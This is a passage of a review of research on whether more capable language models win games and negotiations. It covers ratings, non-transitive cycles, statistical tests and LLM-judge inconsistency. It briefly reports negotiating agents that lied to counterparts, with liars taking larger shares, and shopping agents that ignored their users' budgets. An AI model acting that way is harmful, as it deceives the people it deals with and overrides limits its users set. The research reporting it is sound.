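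Even so, Astra's estimated strength was below average in one simple game, at −0.95 chips. The game has a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen, so that player knows the other has either the jack or the king. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. If both cards are equally likely, about 41% of these bets are bluffs, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding.

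GPT-5.4 was right to fold the queen only because its opponents in the tournament hardly ever bluffed, so the bettor almost always held the king. If it always folded the queen, an opponent who knew this could bluff with every jack and take the pot whenever GPT-5.4 held the queen.

Astra did bluff with the jack against Llama, but Llama called with the queen every time, and Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra still led Llama by an average of 0.9 chips in this game, because Llama also called when Astra held the king. Based on the ratings, a model of average strength in this game would have led Llama by about 1.85 chips. This is an example of a strong agent winning less from a weak opponent than other agents would, not a reversal. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the estimate comes from few deals.

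Astra could have stopped bluffing if it had known that Llama always called. To test the value of such knowledge, the researchers had models play fixed programs, sometimes with the program's strategy written out in the prompt. Seeing the strategy was worth about 0.7 chips per game. In five solved games, they scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best:

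| | Strategy shown | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The two leading models exploited a strategy almost perfectly when told what it was, while Llama did no better with the information than without it. Single deals gave the models almost no chance to discover an opponent's habits for themselves, so the tournament may understate how well capable models would exploit weak ones over a long match.

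### When a weaker opponent gets better results

An agent can also do worse against a weaker opponent than against a perfect one. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had nine language models play tic-tac-toe, which ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Each model played 100 games against a perfect player and 100 against a search program that judged moves from 1,000 random simulations and could therefore make mistakes. A failure means the model returned an illegal or unreadable move.

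These are the results for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI:

| Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 83 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Search program | 0 | 68 | 9 | 23 |
| Perfect player | 0 | 80 | 12 | 8 |

If failures count as losses, the search program won 32 games against GPT-OSS and the perfect player won only 20. The whole difference comes from failures. GPT-OSS drew 88% of the games it finished against the search program and 87% of those it finished against the perfect player. The gap in failures is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, although it stands out partly because it is the most extreme result among nine models.

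Rada and Lisý suggest that perfect play leads to familiar positions, while the search program's occasional mistakes lead to positions rare in training data. That is plausible, but random moves should lead to even rarer positions, and GPT-OSS failed in only 7 games against an opponent that moved randomly. Those games may have ended too quickly for many failures to occur.

None of the other models showed the same pattern. Across all nine, the perfect player won 93 games and the search program 87, counting failures. The models won only two of their 900 games against the search program, so the two opponents were also close in strength. The result is narrow, but it shows that an evaluator cannot assume a model's score will fall steadily as its opponents improve. It also shows that a loss may have more to do with illegal moves than with strategy.

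### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes that cycles in zero-sum games are most common among agents of middling skill and become rarer towards the top and bottom. If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to nearly everyone, but there are many styles in between. These styles have different strengths, so each may do well against some of the others and badly against the rest.

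Part of the argument is a proof that long cycles exist. Suppose each player can use its early moves to send n bits of information while either player can still win. Then any pattern of wins, draws and losses is possible among 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down. Each strategy identifies itself by its opening moves, recognises its opponent the same way, and then plays out the result the pattern requires. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But nobody would normally play these strategies, and the proof does not show that cycles become less common among the strongest strategies.

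The evidence for the shape comes from experiments on nine games, including Go, tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II. The experiments used Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium mix for a pool of strategies, sets aside the strategies in that mix as the top cluster, and repeats the process on the rest. If the strategies have a strict order, each forms its own cluster, while rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster because they beat one another in a cycle. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the ranking.

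Most of the strategies in those experiments came from search programs set to different depths, which may not play as people do. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, therefore analysed over a billion online games between humans. They measured cycling by cluster size and by the number of three-way cycles, and both peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700. Most players' ratings are also in that range, so they suggest that cycles make it harder for players to improve, though the overlap alone can't establish this. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same overall shape in human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess).

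Wang and colleagues present their Go result as a challenge to the hypothesis, because KataGo is near the top and still belongs to a cycle with a novice. The result is a bigger problem for the formal version of the hypothesis, which divides strategies into layers so that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Members of a cycle must then be in the same layer, so KataGo and the novice share one. Any player who beats the novice and loses to KataGo must also be in that layer, and this includes nearly every human player.

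A defender of the hypothesis could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play, where the top should be narrowest. The experiments also sampled agents that were trying to play well in general, not adversaries trained against one opponent. The hypothesis may therefore be a reasonable guide to pools of ordinary agents but not to pools that contain specialists.

### Whether the hypothesis can apply to negotiation

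The hypothesis covers only symmetric two-player zero-sum games, and negotiation is not zero-sum. An evaluator can make it symmetric and zero-sum by having the agents swap seats and scoring each match by the difference between their payoffs. Long cycles are then possible in negotiation too, because agents can identify themselves through messages before they agree on a deal. But the top of this new game would contain agents that never finish behind, even if they earn very little, such as the hardliner that refuses any deal below 70 points out of 100.

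If the evaluator counts points instead, the reason for expecting a narrow top no longer applies. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy for one side gets the same average result against any equilibrium strategy for the other. In negotiation, two agents can each play a strategy that is part of some equilibrium and still do badly together. The hardliner's demand for 70 is a best response to an opponent who will accept 30, and the fair player's demand for 50 is a best response to one who insists on half, but the two deadlock when they meet. An agent can be better at working out best responses and still not know which equilibrium its opponent's strategy belongs to, so results could depend on the pairing even among excellent negotiators.

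Shadarevian and colleagues built games to test their ranking, including a negotiation over a four-issue contract. They ranked ten models on the negotiation by difference in payoffs and by each model's own earnings, and both rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with the betting leaderboard. Models in this pool that were better at betting therefore tended to be better at bargaining. But the models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, and an overall ranking can be stable across such a wide range even if the closely matched models at the top form cycles.

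## Whether stronger models win negotiations in 2025 and 2026

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 find that more capable models get better results in negotiations on average. The strongest models usually finish near the top. General capability predicts results much less well further down the rankings, and some models that do well at other tasks bargain worse than much weaker ones.

### More capable models take more on average

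*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, provides the broadest evidence for the usual assumption that stronger models win. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, using LMArena ratings as the outside measure of capability. The agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty or decided together which projects to fund. Zhang and colleagues also varied how far the agents' interests conflicted and how many took part, up to ten.

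More capable agents increased the total gains and also took more from weaker opponents. A person who switches to a better agent may therefore benefit partly at the other side's expense. Giving models more tokens to reason with did not reliably improve their bargaining, so the advantage of highly rated models probably doesn't come only from thinking for longer.

A Princeton senior thesis from April 2026, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, explains how to judge whether an agent took more than its fair share. In the first two games, the fair result is Nash's bargaining solution. In the third, it is for each agent to pay towards a project according to how much it benefits. The thesis reports the clearest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, but the conference paper describes treaty bargaining as the game that differences in capability disrupted least. It is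 therefore unclear which kinds of negotiation favour strong models most.

Thirty models form 435 pairs. If the 5,000 games were spread evenly over those pairs and the three settings, each pair would have played about four games per setting. Four games are too few to tell which of two models negotiates better, but thousands of games can reveal a trend across all the models. The trend supports the assumption that stronger models do better on average, but weaker models could still beat stronger ones in many pairs.

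Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of agents that buy and sell consumer goods for their users. According to a summary by Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) in *The Illusion of Rationality*, people whose agents ran on less capable models were at a systematic disadvantage. Some agents also ignored their users' budgets, and some pairs deadlocked even though a deal would have suited both sides. The disadvantage is an average, so a particular weak model could still do well against a particular strong one.

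### Opening high and then conceding

A round-robin from April 2026 shows in more detail how strong models win. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models bargained over the prices of 600 products in every pairing, including with copies of themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. For 400 of the products, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. For the other 200, any deal would leave at least one side worse off.

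The next table gives each model's average share of the available gain on the 400 products, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| | As buyer | As seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% | 37.9% |

Sellers did better because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the strongest general models in the group, and they came first and second in both roles. The order of the other three depended on the role.

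As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. As a buyer, it conceded the least. It also reached a deal more often than any other model in both roles, in 98.0% of negotiations as buyer and 95.6% as seller.

As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead conceded 67% of its remaining margin per round and finished in the fewest rounds. Despite these concessions, it closed only 86.4% of deals, the lowest rate of any buyer.

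This differs from the commitment Schelling described because o3 could still concede. It relied on the buyer not knowing the seller's minimum price, and avoided deadlock by lowering its demand when it had to.

The evidence that o3 succeeded is stronger than the evidence that this strategy was the cause, because only five models were compared and many other differences between them could explain the results. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well by opening much lower and conceding the least, only 43% of its margin per round. The prompt also advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. Part of o3's advantage may have come from following this advice better, which is itself a kind of capability.

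Individual pairings also favoured o3. In completed deals, it took 88% of the gain when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% when buying from DeepSeek-V3. Combined with o3's averages, these figures imply that it took more than half of the gain against each model across the two roles.

The 200 products with no acceptable price show a stronger model taking advantage of weaker ones even more clearly. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, though the seller would have done better to walk away. o3 made the equivalent mistake in at most 0.5% of them.

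### Different strategies and one dominant model

Ríos and colleagues asked whether better general reasoning leads models towards the same rational way of bargaining, and concluded that it does not. They tested six models available in late 2025. In their main experiment, a seller with an item that cost 40 bargained with a buyer who valued it at 60. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

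Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the second-highest average payoff as a seller but did clearly worse than most models as a buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although Ríos and colleagues describe its general benchmark scores as very close to GPT-4.1's. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. In a second game, it also kept noticeably more than other models when proposing how to divide resources.

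The models also differed in self-play. Ríos and colleagues widened the gap between the item's cost and its value to the buyer. The seller earned more than the buyer at first, but the buyer overtook it at a gap of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini.

One reason may be how the sellers chose their opening prices. Across 100 self-play games with varying costs, both models often opened at 50 or another round number regardless of cost. The final price followed the opening price closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. If the opening price barely changes as the item becomes more valuable to the buyer, the buyer will get most of the extra gain.

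Rational agents can settle on different equilibria, so the variety of strategies that Ríos and colleagues treat as evidence against rational play is also consistent with it. The opening offers at round numbers are better evidence of a flaw, because a seller should take its own costs into account.

One of the strongest models in the pool dominated these games, so variety also doesn't imply that stronger models lose. But testing a model in only one role can mislead an evaluator, as someone who tested Claude only as a seller would have overestimated it.

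### How scaffolding changes the ranking

The result of a negotiation also depends on the software around the model. *PieArena* compares 13 models with and without scaffolding, which here means two extra modules. One keeps track of the negotiation and infers what the other side wants, and the other plans each round. The models played three scenarios adapted from business-school courses, one about price alone and two with several issues. Every pair of models met 12 times in each scenario, with each model playing each role six times.

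Scaffolding helped the weaker models most. In the scenarios with several issues, it moved Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 from 12th to 7th and xAI's Grok 3 mini from 11th to 8th. In the price negotiation, it moved OpenAI's o4-mini from 8th to 6th and Grok 4 from 5th to 3rd.

Self-play suggests why. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer and were scored on their combined gain as a percentage of the maximum possible. Each model played 20 negotiations in each condition. For comparison, pairs of business students averaged 87%.

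| | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

GPT-5 already found nearly all the available trades. The other models missed many of them, and prompts to think about the other side's priorities helped them find more. These prompts appear to supply some of the ability that separates stronger negotiators from weaker ones.

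These experiments show that changing the scaffolding can change the order of the models, even when every model gets the same scaffolding. The ranking therefore describes agents, meaning models combined with their scaffolding, and an evaluator should be cautious about attributing it to the models alone. The experiments do not show that a weak model with scaffolding beats a strong one without it, because the rankings with and without scaffolding are separate.

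The unscaffolded results were also only loosely related to general capability. GPT-5 clearly won the price negotiation, although the pool included its successor, GPT-5.2. In the job-offer negotiations, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a slightly lower combined gain than copies of ERNIE-4.5.

Honesty may be part of the explanation. Another language model judged how often each agent lied, and agents that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. Grok 4's lie rate was about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro's was about 40%. Two models with the same general capability may have learned to bluff to very different degrees.

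### A rigid program as an opponent

Tournaments between language models may not include an opponent that refuses to concede. In a 2025 ICML workshop paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues compared nine variants of language-model agents with one another and with simpler programs, some trained by reinforcement learning and others following fixed rules. The agents had to divide a set of items that each side valued differently.

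Smithline and colleagues analysed the results as a meta-game, in which a player's only move is to choose an agent to negotiate for it. They estimated the payoff for each combination of agents from simulated negotiations, then looked for equilibria, where no player could expect to gain by switching agents. An agent's regret is how much a player who chose it could have gained by choosing the best alternative.

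In one respect, this is a better test than a simple average over whichever opponents the organisers included, because an equilibrium gives weight only to opponents that a sensible player would choose. The result still depends on which agents were available.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best balanced total payoff with fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompts reduced the agents' most obvious mistakes.

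Like the hardliner, a rigid program can beat an agent that gives in, or deadlock with one that holds out for a fair deal. A win for the program is a clear reversal, since it follows a fixed rule and has no general ability, yet finishes ahead of a language model. A deadlock is a poor result for both sides. An evaluator who tested language models only against one another would miss either weakness.

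### Games in which general ability barely matters

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) reports the lowest correlation between bargaining and capability. Ten models played 4,588 matches across 22 games that involve cooperation, bluffing, hidden roles or negotiation. Each model played at least 54 matches of each game, which in two-player games meant six against each opponent.

He and colleagues compared the models' ratings with their scores on outside benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, while ToMBench and FANToM test whether a model understands what other people know and believe. These are the rank correlations:

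| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

The economic games include a two-player bargaining game and a card game based on trading. Models with more general knowledge did no better in these games, but they did much better in games such as Werewolf.

The scoring seems partly responsible. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini, the top model overall, accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. He et al. count the player with the higher score as the winner, so GPT-5-mini lost every match it settled on such terms. But accepting may have earned it more tokens than refusing would have, as it did for the maximiser against a hardliner.

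The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only ten models. A measured value of −0.05 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.6. Seven of the ten models were small, with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

In the same tournament, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, finished last overall but first in three games. One was the Minority Game, in which players try to pick the less popular of two actions. As in matching pennies, a weak player can do well if its choices are hard to predict. This explanation is less convincing for the other two, a bluffing game and a word-guessing game. Luck may also have contributed, since there were 18 competitive games and each model played only 54 matches in most of them.

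### Bargaining compared with other games

The largest recent comparison, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026), covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In its Bargaining game, two agents divide books, hats and basketballs. Each is told only what the items are worth to itself, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The models played 28,326 matches of Bargaining, or about 40 for each pair that met. They also played up to nine other games, including chess, poker and a word-association game, and the paper combines the results from all ten into a single rating.

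The same five models lead both the Bargaining and all-games ratings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first in each, and the other four are Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5. Across all 39 models, the rank correlation between the two ratings is about 0.75. Without the top five, it falls to about 0.62.

These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because Bargaining is one of the ten games in the combined rating. Chess is a better comparison because it involves no negotiation, and its rank correlation with Bargaining across all 39 models is also about 0.62. General playing strength is therefore a useful but rough guide to bargaining results.

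| | Rank in all games | Rank in Bargaining | Bargaining rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 30 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 33 | 142 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21 | 6 | 243 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24 | 35 | 126 |
| Grok 4.5 | 26 | 11 | 218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29 | 19 | 188 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 32 | 10 | 220 |

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest case of a strong model that bargains poorly. Of the 31 models below it in the all-games ranking, 22 have a higher Bargaining rating. For 15 of those 22, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above Opus 5's, so most of these differences are unlikely to be due to luck.

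Claude Opus 4.7, an older model from the same family, is one of the 15. The all-games ratings imply that Opus 5 would get about 67% of the points against Opus 4.7, counting a draw as half a point, but the Bargaining ratings imply that Opus 4.7 would get about 55%. The Bargaining ratings also imply that Grok 4.20 Reasoning, which ranks 24 places below Opus 5 overall, would get about 60% against Opus 5.

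These reversals are probably real, but they are predictions from ratings, which combine results against many opponents and so cannot show for certain what happened between two particular models. Opus 5 could have a winning record against Opus 4.7 and still have a lower rating because it did worse against other models.

The Bargaining ratings also count wins and ignore payoff size, so an agent can raise its rating by turning down a profitable deal that would leave it behind its opponent. Opus 5 may be a worse negotiator than its rank in other games suggests, or it may accept more deals that earn it points but make it lose the match. Average payoffs would help distinguish these explanations.

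### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* gives the head-to-head results in each game for one pair, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which played 378 matches against each other. When the pool had 23 models, their all-games ratings were almost identical, at 247 for Opus 5 and 243 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
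| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |

Opus 5 won 54 of 68 matches in the first four games, in which both players can see the whole board. Sol did better in poker and Bargaining, where each side has private information. The researchers take this to mean that Opus 5 is stronger at planning and spatial reasoning, and Sol at social reasoning and dealing with uncertainty. Chess and Dark Hex don't fit this pattern, since Sol won every chess match and Opus 5 did better in Dark Hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's moves.

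The strength of the evidence also varies by game. If the two models were equally good at poker, a result at least as lopsided as 118 to 82 would occur only about 1% of the time. In Bargaining, only ten matches had a winner, and a split of 8 to 2 or wider would occur about 11% of the time by chance. The full Bargaining ratings are stronger evidence because they use many more matches. Sol leads by 65 points in those ratings, which implies a score of about 59% against Opus 5. It actually scored 64%, counting each draw as half a win.

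The amount of reasoning each model did could partly explain the results. Sol used about twice as many reasoning tokens per turn as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining, while Opus 5 used 1.7 to 3 times as many as Sol in the five board games it won. But Opus 5 also used three times as many in the Coin Game, where the two finished level.

Effort doesn't explain the wider Bargaining ranking either. Grok 4.7 used about 66,000 tokens per turn and ranked 26th, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 2,200 and ranked 6th. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that more reasoning does not reliably improve bargaining, although comparing different models can't show how well one model would bargain if it reasoned for longer.

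Whether the Bargaining result counts as a reversal depends on how strength is measured outside Bargaining. Opus 5 is stronger at most of the board games, but Sol is far stronger at chess. Their overall ratings were nearly tied at first, but after 16 more models joined the pool, Opus 5 was rated 248 and Sol 222, although neither model had changed. The results are better evidence of different strengths than of a stronger model losing to a weaker one.

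### Reversals without a demonstrated cycle

The studies support different conclusions because they measure different things, and only some of them give results for individual pairs.

| | Evidence about the assumption | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Stronger models do better on average | Trend across models |
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* | The two strongest models lead in both roles | Every pairing, by role |
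| Ríos and colleagues | One model dominates, but others change rank with their role | Averages for the price game, pair results for two other games |
| *PieArena* | Ranks change with scaffolding | One rating per model in each condition |
| Smithline and colleagues | Possible reversals against a rigid program | Equilibria of a meta-game |
| He and colleagues | Almost no correlation in economic games | Ratings by game and type of game |
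| *Schedule, Rank, Profile* | Moderate correlation, with probable reversals | Ratings by game, and one pair in full |

None of these findings is a cycle, and a cycle cannot be detected from ratings alone. The April 2026 round-robin is much better suited to finding one because each pair of its five models negotiated 1,200 times, with the roles swapped for half of the negotiations. Five models make ten trios, any of which could form a cycle.

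## Telling a real cycle from chance

Short tournaments can produce apparent cycles by chance. If three agents are equally good, the winner of each pairing is as random as a coin flip. The three pairings then have eight equally likely combinations of results, and two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so a cycle appears one time in four.

Ten agents form 120 trios. If all ten are equally strong, their results contain 30 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the chance of no cycles is about one in ten million. An evaluator who found 30 cycles would learn only that the agents are hard to tell apart. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are also known to be ubiquitous in voting when the options are nearly equal.

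Most pools contain agents of different strengths, which should produce fewer cycles by chance than equally matched agents would. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026), a statistics paper on counting three-way cycles, says that treating all players as equal is often unrealistic. A better baseline than the coin flip is to fit ratings to the results, simulate many tournaments of the same size in which those ratings alone set the odds of each game, and count the cycles. The actual results suggest that some cycles are real only if they contain more cycles than the simulations do.

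For example, suppose A beats B in 55% of matches and B beats C in 55%. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that A beats C in about 60%. These win rates contain no cycle, but a tournament can still show one by chance. The table uses odd numbers of matches so that no pairing can end in a tie.

| Matches per pair | Chance of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 401 | 0.05% |

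### How many matches a cycle needs

After n matches between two evenly matched agents, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n. Each pair in Kaggle's chess tournament played 40 matches, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a 55% win rate is indistinguishable from 50%.

By the usual 5% standard, an evaluator can call a result different from 50% when it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. For a result of 55%, this takes 384 matches:

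$$\frac{0.05}{0.5/\sqrt{n}} = 1.96 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 384$$

But an agent whose true win rate is 55% will score below 55% in about half of such series and so fail the test. To pass 80% of the time, it needs about 780 matches. An agent with a true win rate of 60% needs about 190, and one with 52% needs about 4,900.

A cycle takes more matches to establish because all three pairings have to hold. If A beats B and B beats C, but C's apparent lead over A is luck, the three agents have an ordinary ranking. The evidence for a cycle is therefore only as strong as the evidence for its least certain pairing.

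Suppose a cycle is real and each winner takes 55% of its matches. With 780 matches per pair, each pairing has an 80% chance of passing the test, but the chance that all three pass is only 51% (0.8³). An 80% chance of confirming the whole cycle requires about 1,170 matches per pair, or 3,500 in total. In the 2024 negotiation study, some pairings in the apparent cycles produced only a handful of deals.

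Requiring all three pairings to pass removes most false cycles. Among ten equal agents, the expected number falls from 30 to about 0.004. The risk is highest for a trio in which A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and A and C are exactly even. C's results against A will then pass the test by luck one time in 40, so an evaluator who searches many such trios should expect to find a false cycle eventually.

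A reversal takes less evidence to establish than a cycle, because it depends on only one pairing. In the Kaggle poker tournament, GPT-5 mini's 65% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview is three to four standard errors above even. That is hard to attribute to chance, even as the standout among 45 pairings.

### Resampling the Werewolf results

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked for cycles among the eight models that played Werewolf on Kaggle's platform. Werewolf has no two-player matches, so they counted a vote for one model over another whenever it scored higher in the same game. Over 31,472 games, they found a consistent order with no cycles. Eight models form 56 trios, so deciding each pair by coin flip would have produced 14 three-way cycles on average.

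To see how much this depended on luck, they used the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if the study were repeated. They drew 31,472 games at random from the record, putting each game back after drawing it, so the sample included some games several times and left out about 37% of the games in the record. They then counted the cycles in the sample, and repeated this 1,000 times.

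The samples contained 0.047 cycles on average, so at least 95% of them had none. When the researchers drew only 1,000 games per sample, the average rose to 2.048. The same eight models would therefore often appear to form cycles in a tournament of 1,000 games, although the full record contains none. Playing more games removes cycles that come from luck and makes real ones clearer.

This is good evidence against cycles in Werewolf, but weaker evidence against them in two-player games. Each result depends on eight players, so the other six dilute any advantage one model has against a particular opponent. Vote totals over thousands of such games mostly reflect how much each model helps its team in general, which is likely to produce a consistent order. In two-player poker or negotiation, there are no other players to dilute the effect of one agent's style on another.

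A bootstrap is also misleading if it treats connected results as independent. For poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole sessions of 100 hands, because the models could see the earlier hands in a session and adapt to them. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, the later evaluation of 39 models on the same platform, reports that counting each team game as four separate results made its error bars about 8% too narrow.

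### Faults that imitate a cycle

The bootstrap estimates only how much the results could vary by chance. If the tournament has a fault, every resample will contain it, and playing more matches will make a false cycle look more convincing.

Seat advantage is the simplest example. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games. If three equally skilled agents play it, and A always moves first against B, B against C, and C against A, each will beat the next about 62% of the time. After 1,000 matches per pair, the cycle will be statistically significant on any test.

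The remedy is to play mirrored games, with the seats swapped, as in Kaggle's poker tournament. The scheduling software in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* can also use the same random seed for both matches, which removes some of the luck of the deal. When the researchers accounted for the mirroring, their error bars narrowed by about 12% in Bargaining and 10% in poker. Werewolf has too many seats for a simple swap, so Kaggle's rules rotate who speaks first and who votes first each round.

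An uneven schedule can also create a cycle when evaluators combine results from several games. Suppose A is the best of three agents at chess, B at poker and C at negotiation. If A and B mostly meet at chess, B and C at poker, and C and A in negotiation, the combined results form a cycle, even if no single game has one. To avoid this, evaluators should have every pair play the same number of matches in each game, and look for cycles one game at a time.

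Pairs that have never played each other cause a related problem. *The Network HHD* (2020), a paper on measuring cycles in competition, reports that common ways of filling in missing results overestimate the number of cycles. Counting only trios in which all three pairs have played is safer.

Changing a model's prompts or software can turn it into a different agent with the same name. If the old version of A lost to C, but the new version beats B and B beats C, the records show a cycle that never existed among any three agents. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, eight models played again after an upgrade to the software that connects models to the games, and their overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 unchanged models moved by at most 27 points, so the larger gains probably came from the upgrade. A gain of 101 points implies that the new agent would beat the old one about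 64% of the time.

The researchers avoided the problem by entering each upgraded model as a new competitor and leaving the old version's games out of the new ratings. Evaluators should do the same whenever a prompt, a rule or the underlying model changes.

### Judges that contradict themselves

The games on Kaggle's platform have rules that determine the winner. For tasks without such rules, like answering open-ended questions, evaluators often have another language model judge which of two answers is better. A cycle can then come from the judge rather than the competitors.

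Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed model. They had judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction and measured how often the preferences were inconsistent. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent 4.0% of the time when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

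These inconsistencies mostly cancelled out over the whole set of instructions. When GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from 20 models and saw each pair in both orders, the overall win rates contained no cycles. When the researchers showed each pair only once, in a random order, a few cycles appeared. As with the Werewolf result, a small, noisy sample contained cycles that a larger, better balanced one did not.

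Weaker violations of transitivity still remained. The ranking depended on which model the others were compared with, just as A and B changed places in the earlier example when C was the standard opponent. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. Doing so raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

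Newer judges have similar problems. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Rewording the prompt does not seem to be enough, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

Much of the trouble comes from the order in which the judge reads the answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of 200 news articles. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

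Zarei and colleagues then looked only at trios of summaries in which the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these trios formed cycles. This is reassuring, but it understates how common cycles are, because the filter removes the close comparisons in which they are most likely. For some judges, the filter left fewer than 165 of 800 trios.

The remedy is to show the judge both orders and let it call a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and had the judge assess each criterion before deciding, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%. A judge that can call a tie has less need to choose arbitrarily between equals, and such choices produce chance cycles.

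### How a schedule can miss a real cycle

An evaluator can also miss a real cycle, especially when ratings determine which matches take place.

Playing every pair many times is expensive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* estimates that a full set of matches between its 39 models would have cost $3.8 million in model usage. The researchers instead used a scheduler that plays fewer matches between pairs whose order already seems clear. This cut the number of games by 61.7%, from 384,200 to 147,015, and lowered the cost to $1.4 million.

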